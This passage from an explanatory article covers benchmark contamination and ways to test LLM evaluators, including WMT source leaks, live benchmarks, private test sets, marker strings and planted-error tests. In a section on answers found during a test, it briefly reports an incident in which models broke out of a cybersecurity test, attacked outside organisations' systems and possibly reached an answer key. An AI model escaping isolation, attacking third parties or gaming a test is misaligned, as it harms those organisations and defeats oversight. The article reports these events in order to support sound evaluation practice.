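
WMT25's Japanese fiction consisted of two short stories by Yamamoto Shūgorō, from 1938 and 1942. The organisers took them from the free digital archive Aozora Bunko, where they had looked for recently published stories. The archive's publication date is the date of the upload, so a model could have trained on another copy years earlier.

The damage is probably limited because the Chinese references were new. Kocyigit and colleagues found that leaking source sentences without their translations had small and inconsistent effects on BLEU. An older Chinese translation of either story would be more serious, since it would amount to a leaked reference. The fact that fiction was the easiest domain in WMT25 is not a sign of contamination, because the domain also included the English story from 2025 and nobody had selected the fiction for difficulty.

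WMT25's references are therefore new, but not all of its source texts are. The two stories make up 74 of the 334 Japanese segments and affect only Japanese–Chinese. Anyone using that language pair can leave the stories out and check whether the ranking changes.

### WMT26 and the easier 2024 texts

Besides new texts, the task description for WMT26 (2026) introduced instructions for each source, such as to use a formal tone, follow a glossary or preserve a file format. Kocmi (2026) warned in the announcement, *WMT26 General MT shared task*, that ignoring the instructions would count as a translation error. Instructions also make memorised answers less useful, because an informal translation from the training data is wrong if the task calls for a formal one.

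The organisers planned to have people rate every system except broken outliers, and to publish no preliminary automatic ranking. For many language pairs, they planned to use no human reference translations. This saves money and leaves less test data that could leak, but it rules out metrics such as BLEU and chrF, which need a reference.

Another reason to keep replacing the texts is that old ones can become too easy. In a Cohere report, Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues write that WMT24++, an extension of the 2024 test to 55 languages and dialects, is much easier than WMT26 and mostly "solved". Fourteen systems scored between 76.6 and 81.8 on WMT24++ and between 68.2 and 84.4 on WMT26, but the two ranges are not comparable because xCOMET produced the first set of scores and an LLM judge produced the second.

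In Cohere's human check, the same system made major errors more often on WMT26 texts than on WMT24 texts, which is better evidence that the older texts are easier. But a test on which a strong system still makes a major error in about one segment in six is not solved. The report discloses that its lead author also organises WMT's translation task.

### LiveBench and LiveCodeBench

Two benchmarks with automatically checkable answers were designed to be updated more often than WMT. One of them, LiveBench, covers 18 tasks in areas such as maths, coding and language. Each monthly update replaces about a sixth of the questions, so replacing them all should take about six months. White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) withhold new questions for a month and mainly replace the oldest tasks and those that are easiest for current models. To keep the work manageable, they limit the leaderboard to about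 50 models and run them on 200 questions a month.

Removing easy tasks probably also removes some leaked ones, since a leak makes a task look easy. But it makes the benchmark harder with each update, so the same model can score lower on a later version.

LiveBench includes some text-generation tasks, in which models summarise, paraphrase or simplify recent articles from *The Guardian*, or write stories based on them. It scores only whether the reply follows instructions such as a word limit, so it needs no human ratings or LLM judges. But these scores are a poor measure of writing quality, because a summary of the right length with the wrong facts could get full marks.

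LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and labels each with its contest date. New releases keep the old problems, so a tester has to select the problems published after a model's training cutoff. The wiki article *LiveCodeBench* on systems-analysis.ru lists six releases, which grew from 400 problems to 1,055. A score is hard to interpret without the release number and the range of problem dates.

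| | LiveBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of an update | Replaces about a sixth of the questions | Adds new problems and keeps the old ones |
| How testers avoid old items | Use the latest release | Select problems by contest date |
| Newest public questions | Release of 25 November 2024 | April 2025 |

The public versions of LiveBench and LiveCodeBench have fallen behind. According to SourcePulse's *LiveBench by LiveBench*, a summary of the project's code repository, LiveBench is supposed to have monthly releases, but its most recent public questions date from 25 November 2024. The maintainers may be using newer ones that they have not published. On 10 July 2026, LiveCodeBench's latest release still had no problems from after April 2025, according to systems-analysis.ru, and EvalScope's *live code bench* page gives the same total of 1,055 problems. If a model's training data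 run into 2026, neither public set has questions newer than that data. Before relying on a "live" benchmark, a tester should check the date of its newest item.

### What a recent date can prove

A text published after a model's training cutoff is probably new to that model. But a developer's stated cutoff may cover only the first stage of training, and later stages may use newer material. The text may also have circulated before its official publication date, or be a new copy of an older text, like the Japanese stories.

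Some researchers also use dates to detect contamination. If a model does worse on problems published after its training cutoff, they infer that it trained on some of the earlier ones. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) found such drops on LiveCodeBench for GPT-4o (p = 0.023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (p = 0.017). Each model's score dropped at its own cutoff but not at the other dates tested, so it is unlikely that the scores fell because problems were getting harder in general.

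Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) showed in *Test of Time* that this signal can disappear when problems are reworded. They had OpenAI's o4-mini rewrite the statements of 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same solutions still worked. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on the original problems from after their cutoffs, but showed no clear drop on the rewritten ones.

They found something similar with maths and physics papers. An LLM wrote 1,643 multi-step questions from the papers, and eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after their cutoffs. The researchers then removed words from the abstracts of 400 of the papers and asked three of the models to fill in the blanks. All three scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on the later papers.

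The rewritten questions may hide the wording that a model has memorized. To test this, Zhang, Dev and colleagues took 40 papers known to be in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, and estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced each answer. The source paper ranked as the most influential document for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the generated ones.

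The absence of a drop is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark is clean. This also applies to *InteractBench* (2026), a set of programming problems on which GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and four other model configurations showed no sharp change by year of release. This is not an argument against new texts. The experiments are partly encouraging for benchmark writers, because they suggest that exposure to a source helps less when a question requires more than recalling that source.

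### Private test sets

The owner of a private test set runs the tests and publishes only the scores. This requires either a copy of each model or access through the developer's API. Companies rarely share the weights of commercial models, and testing through an API sends every source text to the company whose model is being tested. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) add in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* that private tests are harder for outsiders to verify and that their cost puts open-source developers at a disadvantage. A trusted third party or a secure computing environment can help with verification, but either arrangement needs someone to run it.

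For text generation, the owner can publish the sources and withhold only the references, because leaked references usually do more damage. If an LLM judge compares outputs with the references, the owner should run it locally or use a provider that has agreed not to train on the inputs, since these include the references. In a meta-evaluation benchmark, the owner can withhold the human ratings and ask evaluator teams to submit their scores, as WMT does until it publishes its results.

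Repeated testing can inflate scores even on a secret benchmark. Suppose a developer submits ten equally good versions of a model and reports the best result. If each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the ten will be about 3 points too high on average. Benchmark owners can reduce this inflation by limiting submissions or requiring developers to report every score.

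There is some evidence that private test sets expose inflated scores. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite a private counterpart to the maths test GSM8K, on which accuracy was up to 13% lower than on the public version for model families such as Mistral. But keeping test items private does not keep their source documents out of training data. Angulo and colleagues add that a model may have learned during training an outcome that the test asks it to predict.

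### Why saturation is a different problem

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and colleagues compared 56 public benchmarks with 4 private ones and found no meaningful difference in saturation. They advise benchmark makers not to rely on private test sets alone to prevent saturation.

But their measure of saturation depends on how close the top five models are, not on how they got their scores:

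saturation index = e^(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, the saturation index uses the square root of the number of items, instead of the number itself, to calculate the standard error. Suppose the best model scores 85% and the fifth-best 83% on 400 items. The index is then 0.97, which is classed as very high saturation. If a leak raises every model's score by 5 points, the index becomes 0.96, so it barely changes even though the leak has seriously inflated all the scores.

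A private benchmark can also saturate without contamination, because models have learned to do the task well. Four private benchmarks are too few to establish that private and public benchmarks saturate equally often. If two of the four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate among private benchmarks would run from about 7% to 93%. The study gives good reason to doubt that a private benchmark will stay useful indefinitely, but it does not measure whether secrecy prevents contamination.

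### Licences and marker strings

Benchmark makers who publish their data can discourage people from training on it with a licence that forbids this. However, a licence cannot stop a web crawler, and outsiders can seldom prove a violation when the training data are secret. Some benchmarks have no such rule. WMT26 allows anyone to use its data freely for research, and SourcePulse notes that LiveBench's introductory file does not explicitly state a licence. LiveCodeBench's software has an open licence, but its contest problems come from other websites and may have different terms.

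A marker string is a long random code that benchmark makers add to their files before publishing them. Developers can then search their training data for the code and delete any document that contains it. If they do not, the makers can use the code to detect that a model trained on the file. As in the order test, if the model gives the real code a higher probability than each of 999 random alternatives, p = 1/1000.

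Showing that a model has learned a dataset's marker code is one of the few kinds of evidence that Zhang, Das and colleagues, who criticize membership inference, accept as proof of training. But the test misses copies without the code. Someone who pastes SummEval's summaries into a new file, rewords them or enters them in a chatbot will usually omit it. Placing the code in every record makes this less likely, but testers then have to remove it before showing the texts to a model. Dataset makers should also avoid printing the code in their paper, because a model could learn it there without training on the data.

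### Altering the old items

Rewriting old items costs much less than collecting new ones, especially if an LLM does the work, but people still need to check that each item has the intended meaning. Earlier experiments showed that rewording can make a test much harder, and that a model may still be able to use short answers it has memorised.

*Test of Time* also reworded multiple-choice questions about news events but kept the original options and answers. With the original questions, GPT-4o mini scored 7.6 points lower on events after its cutoff than on earlier ones. With the reworded questions, the gap was still 5.0 points.

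Changing the facts is more effective against memorised references. Suppose an article reports that a council approved a new bridge by 9 votes to 4. The test maker can change the vote to a rejection by 8 to 5 and revise the reference to match. A system that reproduces the original reference will get the main point wrong. This works best with obscure local stories, because a system that has never seen the benchmark may still know the real result of a famous election and be misled by it.

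The method is harder to use with a meta-evaluation benchmark because the original human ratings may no longer apply to the altered text. Changing the article can make a stored summary inaccurate, and changing the summary can affect its fluency or coherence. The altered version can also leak once it is public. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite evidence that recent models have already trained on common disguises, such as shuffled or encoded items. A program that generates a new variation for each test partly avoids this problem, but a model can still learn the pattern behind the variations.

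### Files that are hard to train on

In May 2026, Al-Lawati and colleagues proposed publishing test questions in a form that models can answer but not learn from. When an LLM reads a prompt, each layer computes two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every token. The model stores them in the KV cache and uses them to generate its reply. Al-Lawati and colleagues would publish this cache instead of the question, together with the last token's state just before the final layer. The model can continue from there and answer the question, but there is no text for a crawler to collect.

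A cache works only with the model that produced it, so the plan relies on mathematical mappings that convert it for other models. The files are also large, at 50 GB for 100,000 tokens with Llama 2 7B, although keeping only the most important 0.7% of the cache would reduce this to 350 MB. An uncompressed cache of WMT25's English texts would take up roughly 25 GB.

Al-Lawati and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. Researchers have reconstructed text from caches, although this is much harder with the attention designs common in newer models. Users cannot read the questions to check their quality. Errors from converting the cache could build up over a long answer, which would be a particular problem for text generation. The format is also poorly suited to multi-turn conversations and works only with Transformer models.

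Two other objections are more basic. If a model can use the cache to answer a question, someone can probably get it to repeat the question. A developer could also load the cache as context and train the model to give the published answer, since the keys and values can stay fixed while the model's weights change. The format might prevent accidental exposure, but it would not stop someone who wanted to train on the test.

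Summaries pose a further problem because the proposal publishes the expected answers, which are the reference summaries, as plain text. The articles may already be online, so both could end up in training data. Kocyigit and colleagues found that leaking both sides of a translation in separate files raised scores more than leaking the references alone.

The proposal is a position paper, and its evidence comes mostly from other researchers' work on parts of the design. A full trial would need to compare models' scores on the original questions and on the converted caches before anyone could rely on the proposal.

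### Answers found during the test

A model can come across a benchmark's answers in the test environment as well as through web search. Coding agents, for example, sometimes have access to later versions of the program they are supposed to fix. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which restricting access to those versions lowered the agents' scores.

To measure the inflation from web search, a tester can run the same model with the benchmark's pages accessible and then with them blocked. The comparison should focus on items where the model's log shows that it opened a page containing the answer:

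inflation = share of items with a found answer × (accuracy on them with the page − accuracy on them without it)

Suppose a model finds pages with the answers to 40 of 500 items. It gets 90% of those items right with the pages available and 50% with them blocked. This 40-point difference on 8% of the items inflates its overall score by 3.2 points. It is important to block only the pages with answers, because turning off search altogether would also remove legitimate help.

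Most summarisation and translation tests don't require search, since the task supplies the source text. The simplest solution is to turn search off for both the generation system and the LLM judge. An instruction not to look up the answers isn't a reliable substitute, because the model may not follow it.

Even technical isolation can fail with very capable agents. Angulo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which models broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked other organisations' systems. The developer had deliberately relaxed the safety settings, and accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key when they breached an outside host. Investigators found that the transcripts had been altered, so a tester who needs to be sure isolation held should monitor the network separately.

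### Comparing scores across editions

Scores on a new set of test texts can't be compared directly with scores on the old set. Researchers can convert one scale to the other by running several older systems that didn't train on either set and comparing their scores on both. This is better than running the newest model on the old set, because that model may have trained on it.

Here is an invented example in which systems A, B and C link the two editions.

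| System | Old edition | New edition |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 |
| B | 70 | 62 |
| C | 80 | 74 |
| D, a new system | Not tested | 80 |

The three linking systems fit this line:

new score = 1.2 × old score − 22

System D's 80 on the new edition therefore corresponds to (80 + 22) / 1.2 = 85 on the old one. Without the conversion, D would seem no better than C, which scored 80 on the old edition.

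The converted score depends on the accuracy of the linking systems' scores. If a leak had raised C's old score from 80 to 85, the best-fitting line would put D at 91 instead of 85. D also scored higher than any of the linking systems, so the tester has to assume that the line continues beyond them. Real scores will not fit a line perfectly, and a tester needs more than three linking systems to estimate the uncertainty. Open models are the most practical choice for linking because a company can withdraw a commercial model before the next edition.

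Human ratings are harder to link because the annotators can change along with the texts, and in Cohere's comparison the labels on the rating scale changed too. The share of segments with major errors rose from 14.2% to 34.9% for Mexican Spanish but hardly changed for Italian, so converting ratings the same way for all languages would be misleading.

The organisers can estimate how much of such a change comes from the annotators by asking the new annotators to re-rate a sample of the old translations. Cohere's overall rate was 15.8% for WMT24 and 24.0% for WMT26. If the new annotators found major errors in 20% of the WMT24 segments, about 4 points of the 8-point increase would be due to stricter annotators and the other 4 to harder texts.

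## Building tests for evaluators without new human ratings

Human ratings are the most expensive part of renewing a meta-evaluation benchmark. WMT's organisers collect new ones every year, but few other benchmark organisers can afford to. A cheaper approach is to deliberately add errors to a good text, so that the test's makers know which version is worse without needing human ratings. This works only if an evaluator that detects planted errors also detects the errors real systems make.

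### Planting errors in good texts

Hu and colleagues used this approach in 2025 to build replacements for SummEval and Topical-Chat. They kept the old articles and conversations and created new texts in three steps:

1. GPT-4o writes several summaries or replies for each source, and a program keeps a varied selection.
2. OpenAI's o1 suggests specific kinds of error for each quality, and people edit the list. For consistency, they include wrong names or dates, false causal links and opinions that are not in the article.
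3. o1 inserts errors of randomly chosen kinds. The more errors a text contains, the worse its quality should be.

The SummEval version contains 12,400 texts and cost about $326 in model fees.

Hu and colleagues built two separate tests because they distrusted averaged human ratings. Three annotators using a 1–5 scale can produce 13 different averages, but when Hu's team re-rated pairs from SummEval, they confirmed only 42% of the differences created by averaging, compared with 88% of full-point differences. Each figure comes from a sample of just 50 pairs.

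Keeping only the summaries on which all three annotators agreed would have left 200 of the 1,600 for coherence and 228 for relevance. The first new test therefore uses newly made texts with whole-number ratings, and the second uses no ratings.

### Giving the right rating

In the first test, a judge must give each text the correct rating on the original scale. The number of errors alone cannot determine that rating, because a wrong date may matter much less than a reversed verdict. Hu and colleagues therefore compared each new text with anchors, which are texts from the old benchmark with well-established ratings. They chose five anchors for each rating and quality, preferring texts on which the human annotators and GPT-4o agreed.

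GPT-4o mini compares the new text with every anchor. The text then gets the rating r with the highest fit:

fit = share of (r − 1) anchors it beats + share of (r + 1) anchors it loses to − |wins − losses against r anchors| / number of r anchors

Suppose a new summary has these results:

| Anchors' rating | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 |

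For a rating of 3, the fit is 5/5 + 4/5 − 1/5 = 1.6. It is 0.4 for a rating of 2 and 1.0 for a rating of 4, so the summary gets a 3.

The judge's score on the test is linearly weighted kappa, which penalises a rating in proportion to its distance from the correct one:

κ = 1 − total distance from the correct ratings / total distance expected by chance

Suppose the correct ratings of six replies are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the judge gives 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 3. Two ratings are off by one point each, so the total distance is 2. If the judge had assigned the same six ratings in random order, the average total would be 4.67. Kappa is therefore 1 − 2/4.67 = 0.57. A judge that always answers 2 would get a kappa of 0.

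Unlike a rank correlation, kappa penalises a judge that ranks texts correctly but is too strict or too generous, so this test suits someone who needs a cut-off, for example to keep only summaries rated 4 or higher.

### Choosing between texts one error apart

For the second test, o1 adds errors to a text one at a time and leaves the earlier ones in place, so each version should be slightly worse than the one before. The judge scores every version separately, and its accuracy is the share of neighbouring pairs in which the better version gets the higher score.

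| Errors | Invented summary | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The council approved a new bridge on Monday. Work will start in May. | 9.2 |
| 1 | The council approved a new bridge on Friday. Work will start in May. | 8.5 |
| 2 | The council rejected a new bridge on Friday. Work will start in May. | 5.1 |
| 3 | The council rejected a new bridge on Friday. Work will start in June. | 5.1 |

The judge gets the first two pairs right. It gives the last two summaries the same score, which counts as a mistake, so its accuracy is 2/3.

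This test needs no anchors, because it relies only on the order of texts within one sequence. It suits someone who wants to choose the better of two similar outputs.

### Results for 16 judges

All 16 judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models have replaced most of them. The judges' results are now mainly useful for understanding the tests. The table shows averages over the SummEval and Topical-Chat versions, with ranks in brackets.

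| Judge | Right rating (κ) | Better of two (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.789 (1) | 67.4% (5) |
| CompassJudger-32B | 0.759 (2) | 66.7% (7) |
| Themis-8B | 0.718 (3) | 41.7% (16) |
| Phi-4-14B | 0.701 (4) | 65.8% (8) |
| GPT-4o | 0.697 (5) | 69.4% (2) |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.684 (6) | 68.4% (4) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.673 (7) | 68.9% (3) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.645 (8) | 69.5% (1) |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.634 (9) | 66.9% (6) |
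| Prometheus-2-8x7B | 0.627 (10) | 59.7% (11) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.606 (11) | 65.0% (9) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.599 (12) | 62.5% (10) |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 0.562 (13) | 59.0% (13) |
| CritiqueLLM-6B | 0.415 (14) | 59.6% (12) |
| Prometheus-13B | 0.322 (15) | 48.4% (15) |
| Auto-J-13B | 0.207 (16) | 51.4% (14) |

DeepSeek-V3 rises from 8th on the first test to 1st on the second, while Themis-8B falls from 3rd to last. Hu and colleagues conclude that the tests measure different abilities. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.51, but it rises to 0.77 without Themis-8B, so one judge accounts for much of the disagreement.

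Themis also did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, probably because it gave many neighbouring texts the same score, which the test counts as wrong. Such ties would make it a poor choice for fine comparisons, but they would not mean that it tends to rate the worse text higher.

DeepSeek-V3's first place is also uncertain. The top four judges are within 1.1 points of one another, and the margin of error for a difference between two judges is about 1.6 points if their errors are independent.

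GPT-4o was good at recognising the best and worst texts but too strict with those in between. This lowers its kappa without necessarily affecting its accuracy on pairs.

Accuracy also depends on how the judge answers, and GPT-4o's fell from 66.9% to 40.1% when it compared two SummEval texts directly instead of scoring each one. Hu and colleagues think one error is too small a difference for direct comparison. Their prompt also let the judge call two texts similar, which was always wrong in this test.

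### What the new test inherits

Hu and colleagues present their method as a way to avoid contamination. It does this for the new texts and their labels, which no model could have trained on before they existed, but not for the reused articles and conversations.

The anchors are a more serious weakness, because they determine the ratings in the first test. GPT-4o helped choose them by rating the old texts. If it had memorised any of the human ratings, its agreement with them would be weaker evidence that its own ratings are reliable.

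There were also too few good candidates. All three annotators had given a consistency rating of 4 to just one of SummEval's 1,600 summaries, so at least four of the five anchors for that rating must be summaries on which people disagreed. The new test was meant to avoid this problem.

The new texts can leak too once they are public. But $326 is little enough that a tester could generate a fresh private set for each evaluation.

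The method only partly solves the problem of outdated systems. GPT-4o's summaries are much closer to current ones than those of a 2017 system, but no real system wrote the damaged versions. Each SummEval sequence runs from 0 to 15 errors in a summary of three or four sentences. The fluency errors include bad grammar, misspellings and repetition, which current systems seldom produce. When testing a judge for current systems, it would make sense to include only the first few texts in each sequence and leave out errors that no longer occur.

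### Checks on the labels

Hu and colleagues had two people check 200 of the new SummEval texts, half from each test. The two checkers agreed with the automatic labels 84.5% of the time, with a margin of error of about 5 points. That is good for such a cheap method, but they still disagreed with about one label in six, so a difference of a point or two between evaluators could easily come from wrong labels. Hu and colleagues did not run this check for Topical-Chat.

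In an automatic check, new SummEval texts beat anchors one rating below them in 84–97% of comparisons and lost to anchors one rating above them in 90–96%. But GPT-4o mini made these comparisons and had also used them to assign the ratings, so the check is partly circular. It still exposed a problem with Topical-Chat, where new replies judged on how well they use a given fact lost to anchors with the same rating 69% of the time and won only 26%, so their ratings are probably a little too high.

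### Planted errors and natural ones

An evaluator can pass both tests and still miss the errors that real systems make. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions by querying a database, gives the clearest warning. The researchers planted errors in correct answers and tested whether a confidence score would withhold those answers. For the kinds of error that an LLM judge had to detect, the score withheld 70–90% of the planted cases, but it withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model had produced itself. It also withheld more than a third of the unchanged correct answers, so it was only slightly more likely to withhold a natural error than a correct answer.

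One reason for such a gap is that natural errors are messier than inserted ones. *OptArgus* (2026), a study of errors in mathematical models written by LLMs, notes that one real output may contain several interacting errors, some caused by an earlier mistake. A summariser that confuses two people may also get the motive, the quotation and the outcome wrong. An inserted error is easier to notice because it usually contradicts the correct text around it.

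Planted errors also differ in how hard they are to find. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) inserts subtle, clear and blatant errors into scientific papers, but warns that different types of error with the same label may not be equally difficult. Counting the errors in a summary, as Hu and colleagues do, has a similar weakness. The counts give a reasonable order within one sequence, but a summary with three errors is not necessarily worse than a summary of another article with two.

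*RealMath-Eval* (2026) found a large gap between how well LLM judges marked machine-written maths solutions and how well they marked real students' work. This is another reason to test a judge on the kind of text it will score, even though students are not text-generation systems.

### Judges that resemble the test's makers

Hu and colleagues used OpenAI models for all the automated steps in their tests. GPT-4o wrote the good texts and helped choose the anchors, o1 added the errors, and GPT-4o mini assigned the ratings. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were also among the judges they tested. These judges may recognise errors from a related model more easily, or overrate texts in their own style.

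Two studies of generation systems make this concern plausible. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) had models write translation tests and then take them. The models' own tests favoured them enough to change rankings, and the bias grew when the same model also judged the translations. *Silencer* (2025) also found that models generally did better on tests they had written.

Neither study tested judges on planted errors. Among the 16 judges, OpenAI models took three of the top four places at choosing the better text, but none ranked higher than fifth at giving the right rating. A simple check would be to have a model from a company other than OpenAI plant the errors and see whether the rankings change.

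### Damaging references by degrees

Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, start with existing references and ask an LLM to damage each one to a chosen degree. In their prompt for question answering, the levels are:

- 0: a paraphrase with the same meaning
- 1: slightly simpler or less precise wording
- 2: a missing detail, such as a name or date
- 3: a plausible but wrong detail
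- 4: a major error, such as the wrong person
- 5: a fluent answer that is completely wrong

An evaluator does well if its scores fall as the level of damage rises. Word-overlap formulas such as BLEU often fail this test. If the reference is "The council approved the bridge on Monday", changing "Monday" to "Friday" keeps most of the words, while a correct paraphrase may share only a few. BLEU can therefore score the false version higher than the paraphrase.

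Eigler and colleagues improved on the work of Hu and colleagues by comparing their artificial test directly with human ratings. They ranked 28 versions of seven metrics by their correlation with the damage levels, and again by their correlation with human ratings of real outputs. The Spearman correlation between these two rankings, which they call meta-correlation, measures how well the artificial test can replace the human one. The table gives the lowest and highest results from three LLMs, each with and without examples in the prompt.

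| Task | Data | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | CUS-QA, Czech | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Question answering | MOCHA | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Summarisation | RoSE | 0.04 | 0.83 |
| Translation | English–Czech | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Translation | English–Icelandic | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Translation | Czech–Ukrainian | 0.79 | 0.95 |

The method worked well for short factual answers in Czech. For summaries, the result depended almost entirely on which LLM damaged the texts and how it was prompted, and a tester without human ratings could not know which set-up to trust. The high figure for Czech–Ukrainian is partly an accident, because the standard ROUGE program discards Cyrillic letters, which put the versions of ROUGE near the bottom of both rankings.

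Eigler and colleagues suggest that the English–Czech results are low because the competing systems were all good, which makes evaluators hard to rank even with human ratings. If so, the artificial test may be better than its score indicates, but it is still unproven for the strong systems that people most want to evaluate.

The method can reproduce a ranking without reproducing the correlations. In one English–Czech set-up, a version of chrF had a correlation of 0.42 with the damage levels but only 0.23 with human ratings. The 28 versions also have limited variety because they include four settings of each metric. None was an LLM judge, so the study does not establish whether the method can rank LLM judges. Eigler and colleagues recommend using a small set of human ratings to check the method on any new task or language.

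Hu and colleagues also ran seven of their judges on the SummEval summaries with unanimous human ratings, which allows a rough version of the same comparison. The judges' rankings on the old and new SummEval texts have a Spearman correlation of 0.68 for choosing the better text but only 0.14 for giving the right rating. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, fell from first to sixth at giving the right rating. Seven judges are too few for a firm conclusion, and old texts are an imperfect standard. Still, this result gives little reason to trust the new ranking by kappa without further human ratings.

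### Getting more from a few human ratings

A different way to save money is to have people rate a small sample and use an evaluator to make that sample more informative. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply this idea, called prediction-powered inference, to comparing two translation systems. People rate both systems' translations of some segments, and a metric scores the translations of many more:

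estimated difference = human difference on rated segments + λ × (metric difference on unrated segments − metric difference on rated segments)

Suppose human raters score system A 3.0 points higher than another system on 100 segments. On the metric, A leads by 2.0 points on the same segments but by only 1.2 on 800 unrated ones, which suggests that the rated segments happened to favor A. With λ = 0.5, the estimate of A's lead is 3.0 + 0.5 × (1.2 − 2.0) = 2.6 points.

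The metric can be biased without biasing the estimate. If it always gives A one point too many, both metric differences rise by one and the error cancels out. λ sets the metric's weight, and its best value depends on how closely the metric's score differences follow the human ones. The rated segments must be a random sample, and the metric must behave the same way on both groups. An LLM judge that had memorised leaked ratings for the rated segments would break the second condition.

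Gao and colleagues tested the method on six datasets from WMT22 to WMT24. With an LLM judge alone, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true human difference only about 30% of the time. Combining the judge with human ratings raised this to close to 95% and gave narrower intervals than human ratings alone.

If there are many unrated segments, the share of human ratings saved is approximately the squared correlation between human and metric score differences, so a correlation of 0.6 saves about 36%. Averaging this share over all pairs of systems gives a score for ranking evaluators. A score of 0.4 means a tester needs about 40% fewer ratings for the same precision. The score doesn't measure agreement with humans, because a metric that consistently scores the worse translation higher would save just as many ratings.

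The savings can be small. On the WMT24 Czech–Ukrainian data, the correlation averaged only 0.25 across all metrics and system pairs, and a metric with that correlation would save about 6%.

Very small samples can also make the standard significance test unreliable. In simulations with 20 rated segments, it wrongly declared one system better in up to 12.3% of cases, instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test, which repeatedly flips the signs of the differences at random, stayed close to 5%. Testers should also have people rate both systems on the same segments, because using different segments increased the variance of the estimate by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset.

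Gao and colleagues tested only translation. For summaries or dialogue, a tester would first need a pilot sample to measure how much rating work a metric saves. But unlike planted errors, this method always uses ratings of the systems being compared, so it can't rely on ratings of outdated systems.

### One leaderboard for systems and evaluators

Better evaluators are of little use if people who build generation systems ignore them. In *Bidimensional Leaderboards*, Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022) found that 68% of the translation papers at two major 2021 conferences evaluated their systems with BLEU alone. They proposed Billboard, a leaderboard that accepts both systems' outputs and evaluators. It ranks the evaluators by correlation with expert ratings, then uses the best one to rank the systems. It stores every output and every evaluator's program, so it can rescore old systems whenever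 a better evaluator arrives.

Billboard also fits a weighted combination of three metrics to predict the expert ratings. For Chinese–English translation, the combination had a correlation of 0.61 with the ratings, compared with 0.55 for the best single metric. For summaries, it did worse than the best single metric (0.29 against 0.41), mainly because one unusual system distorted the weights.

Kasai and colleagues used the stored outputs to measure whether metrics favour machine-written text. On Chinese–English, BLEU scores were 0.62 standard deviations higher for machine translations than for human translations that experts considered equally good. The gap was 0.13 for COMET-QE, a trained metric that uses no reference translation. As systems improve, a metric with this bias could rank them above human translators before they translate better.

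The best available evaluator may not be a good one. In January 2022, the top evaluator for summaries was COMET, a metric designed for translation, with a correlation of 0.41. It ranked Lead-3, which simply copies the first three sentences of the article, first among 26 systems.

Billboard makes it easy to update the systems and evaluators but not the human ratings. Its summary leaderboard started with the expert ratings from SummEval, and Kasai and colleagues left collecting newer ratings to future work. Until someone adds ratings of recent outputs, the leaderboard will rank new systems using whichever evaluator was best at scoring older systems.

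## Deciding whether to report, correct or retire a score

How useful a score is depends on the claim it is meant to support, so the first step is to write that claim down. For example, an LLM judge that agreed with people about summaries from 2020 may be fit to catch garbled text from a small model, but that agreement is weak evidence that it can choose between two of the best current models.

### A one-page audit record

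The record below is for an invented benchmark, Harbour News, which tests LLM judges. The benchmark has 500 articles with five rated summaries each, which makes ten pairs per article. Before release, its makers picked 100 articles at random and kept the summaries and ratings for those articles private. A judge's score is the share of pairs in which it prefers the summary that people rated higher. In October 2026 the auditor also paid people to rate two current models' summaries of 200 new articles.

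| Field | Entry for judge J |
|---|---|
| Claim | J can pick the better of two summaries by current models |
| Published score | 80% of 4,000 public pairs |
| Benchmark release date | May 2023 |
| Training cutoff | January 2026, according to J's developer |
| Web access during the test | Off |
| Fields searched and method | Training data secret. Articles: not checked, assumed known. Stored summaries: completion prompts. Ratings: recall prompts, which found nothing |
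| Detector result and error rates | J completed 12 of 200 public summaries word for word, and 1 of 200 private ones (0.5% false positives). Rate of missed leaks unknown |
| Score on a clean subset | 74% of 1,000 private pairs (71–77%) |
| Dates of the scored systems | Five from 2019–2022, two from 2026 |
| Share of human ratings on current systems | 400 of 2,900 summaries, or 14% |
| Score on current systems | 58% of 200 pairs (51–65%) |
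| Decision | Retire the 80% for this claim |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals that treat the pairs as independent. Pairs from the same article share summaries, so the true intervals are somewhat wider.

J scored 6 points lower on the private pairs, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Because the private articles were chosen at random, a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap. Most benchmarks have no private set, so their auditors need an uncontaminated model for comparison, as in the difference-in-differences estimate of inflation.

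Auditors will often have to write "unknown" in some rows. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) found that the developers of only 9 of 30 language models had published enough for outsiders to judge the overlap between training and test data. Confidence intervals are often missing too. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 16% used statistical tests. An auditor should leave the unknown rows in the record, because readers who don't see them may assume those items were checked.

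### When each decision follows

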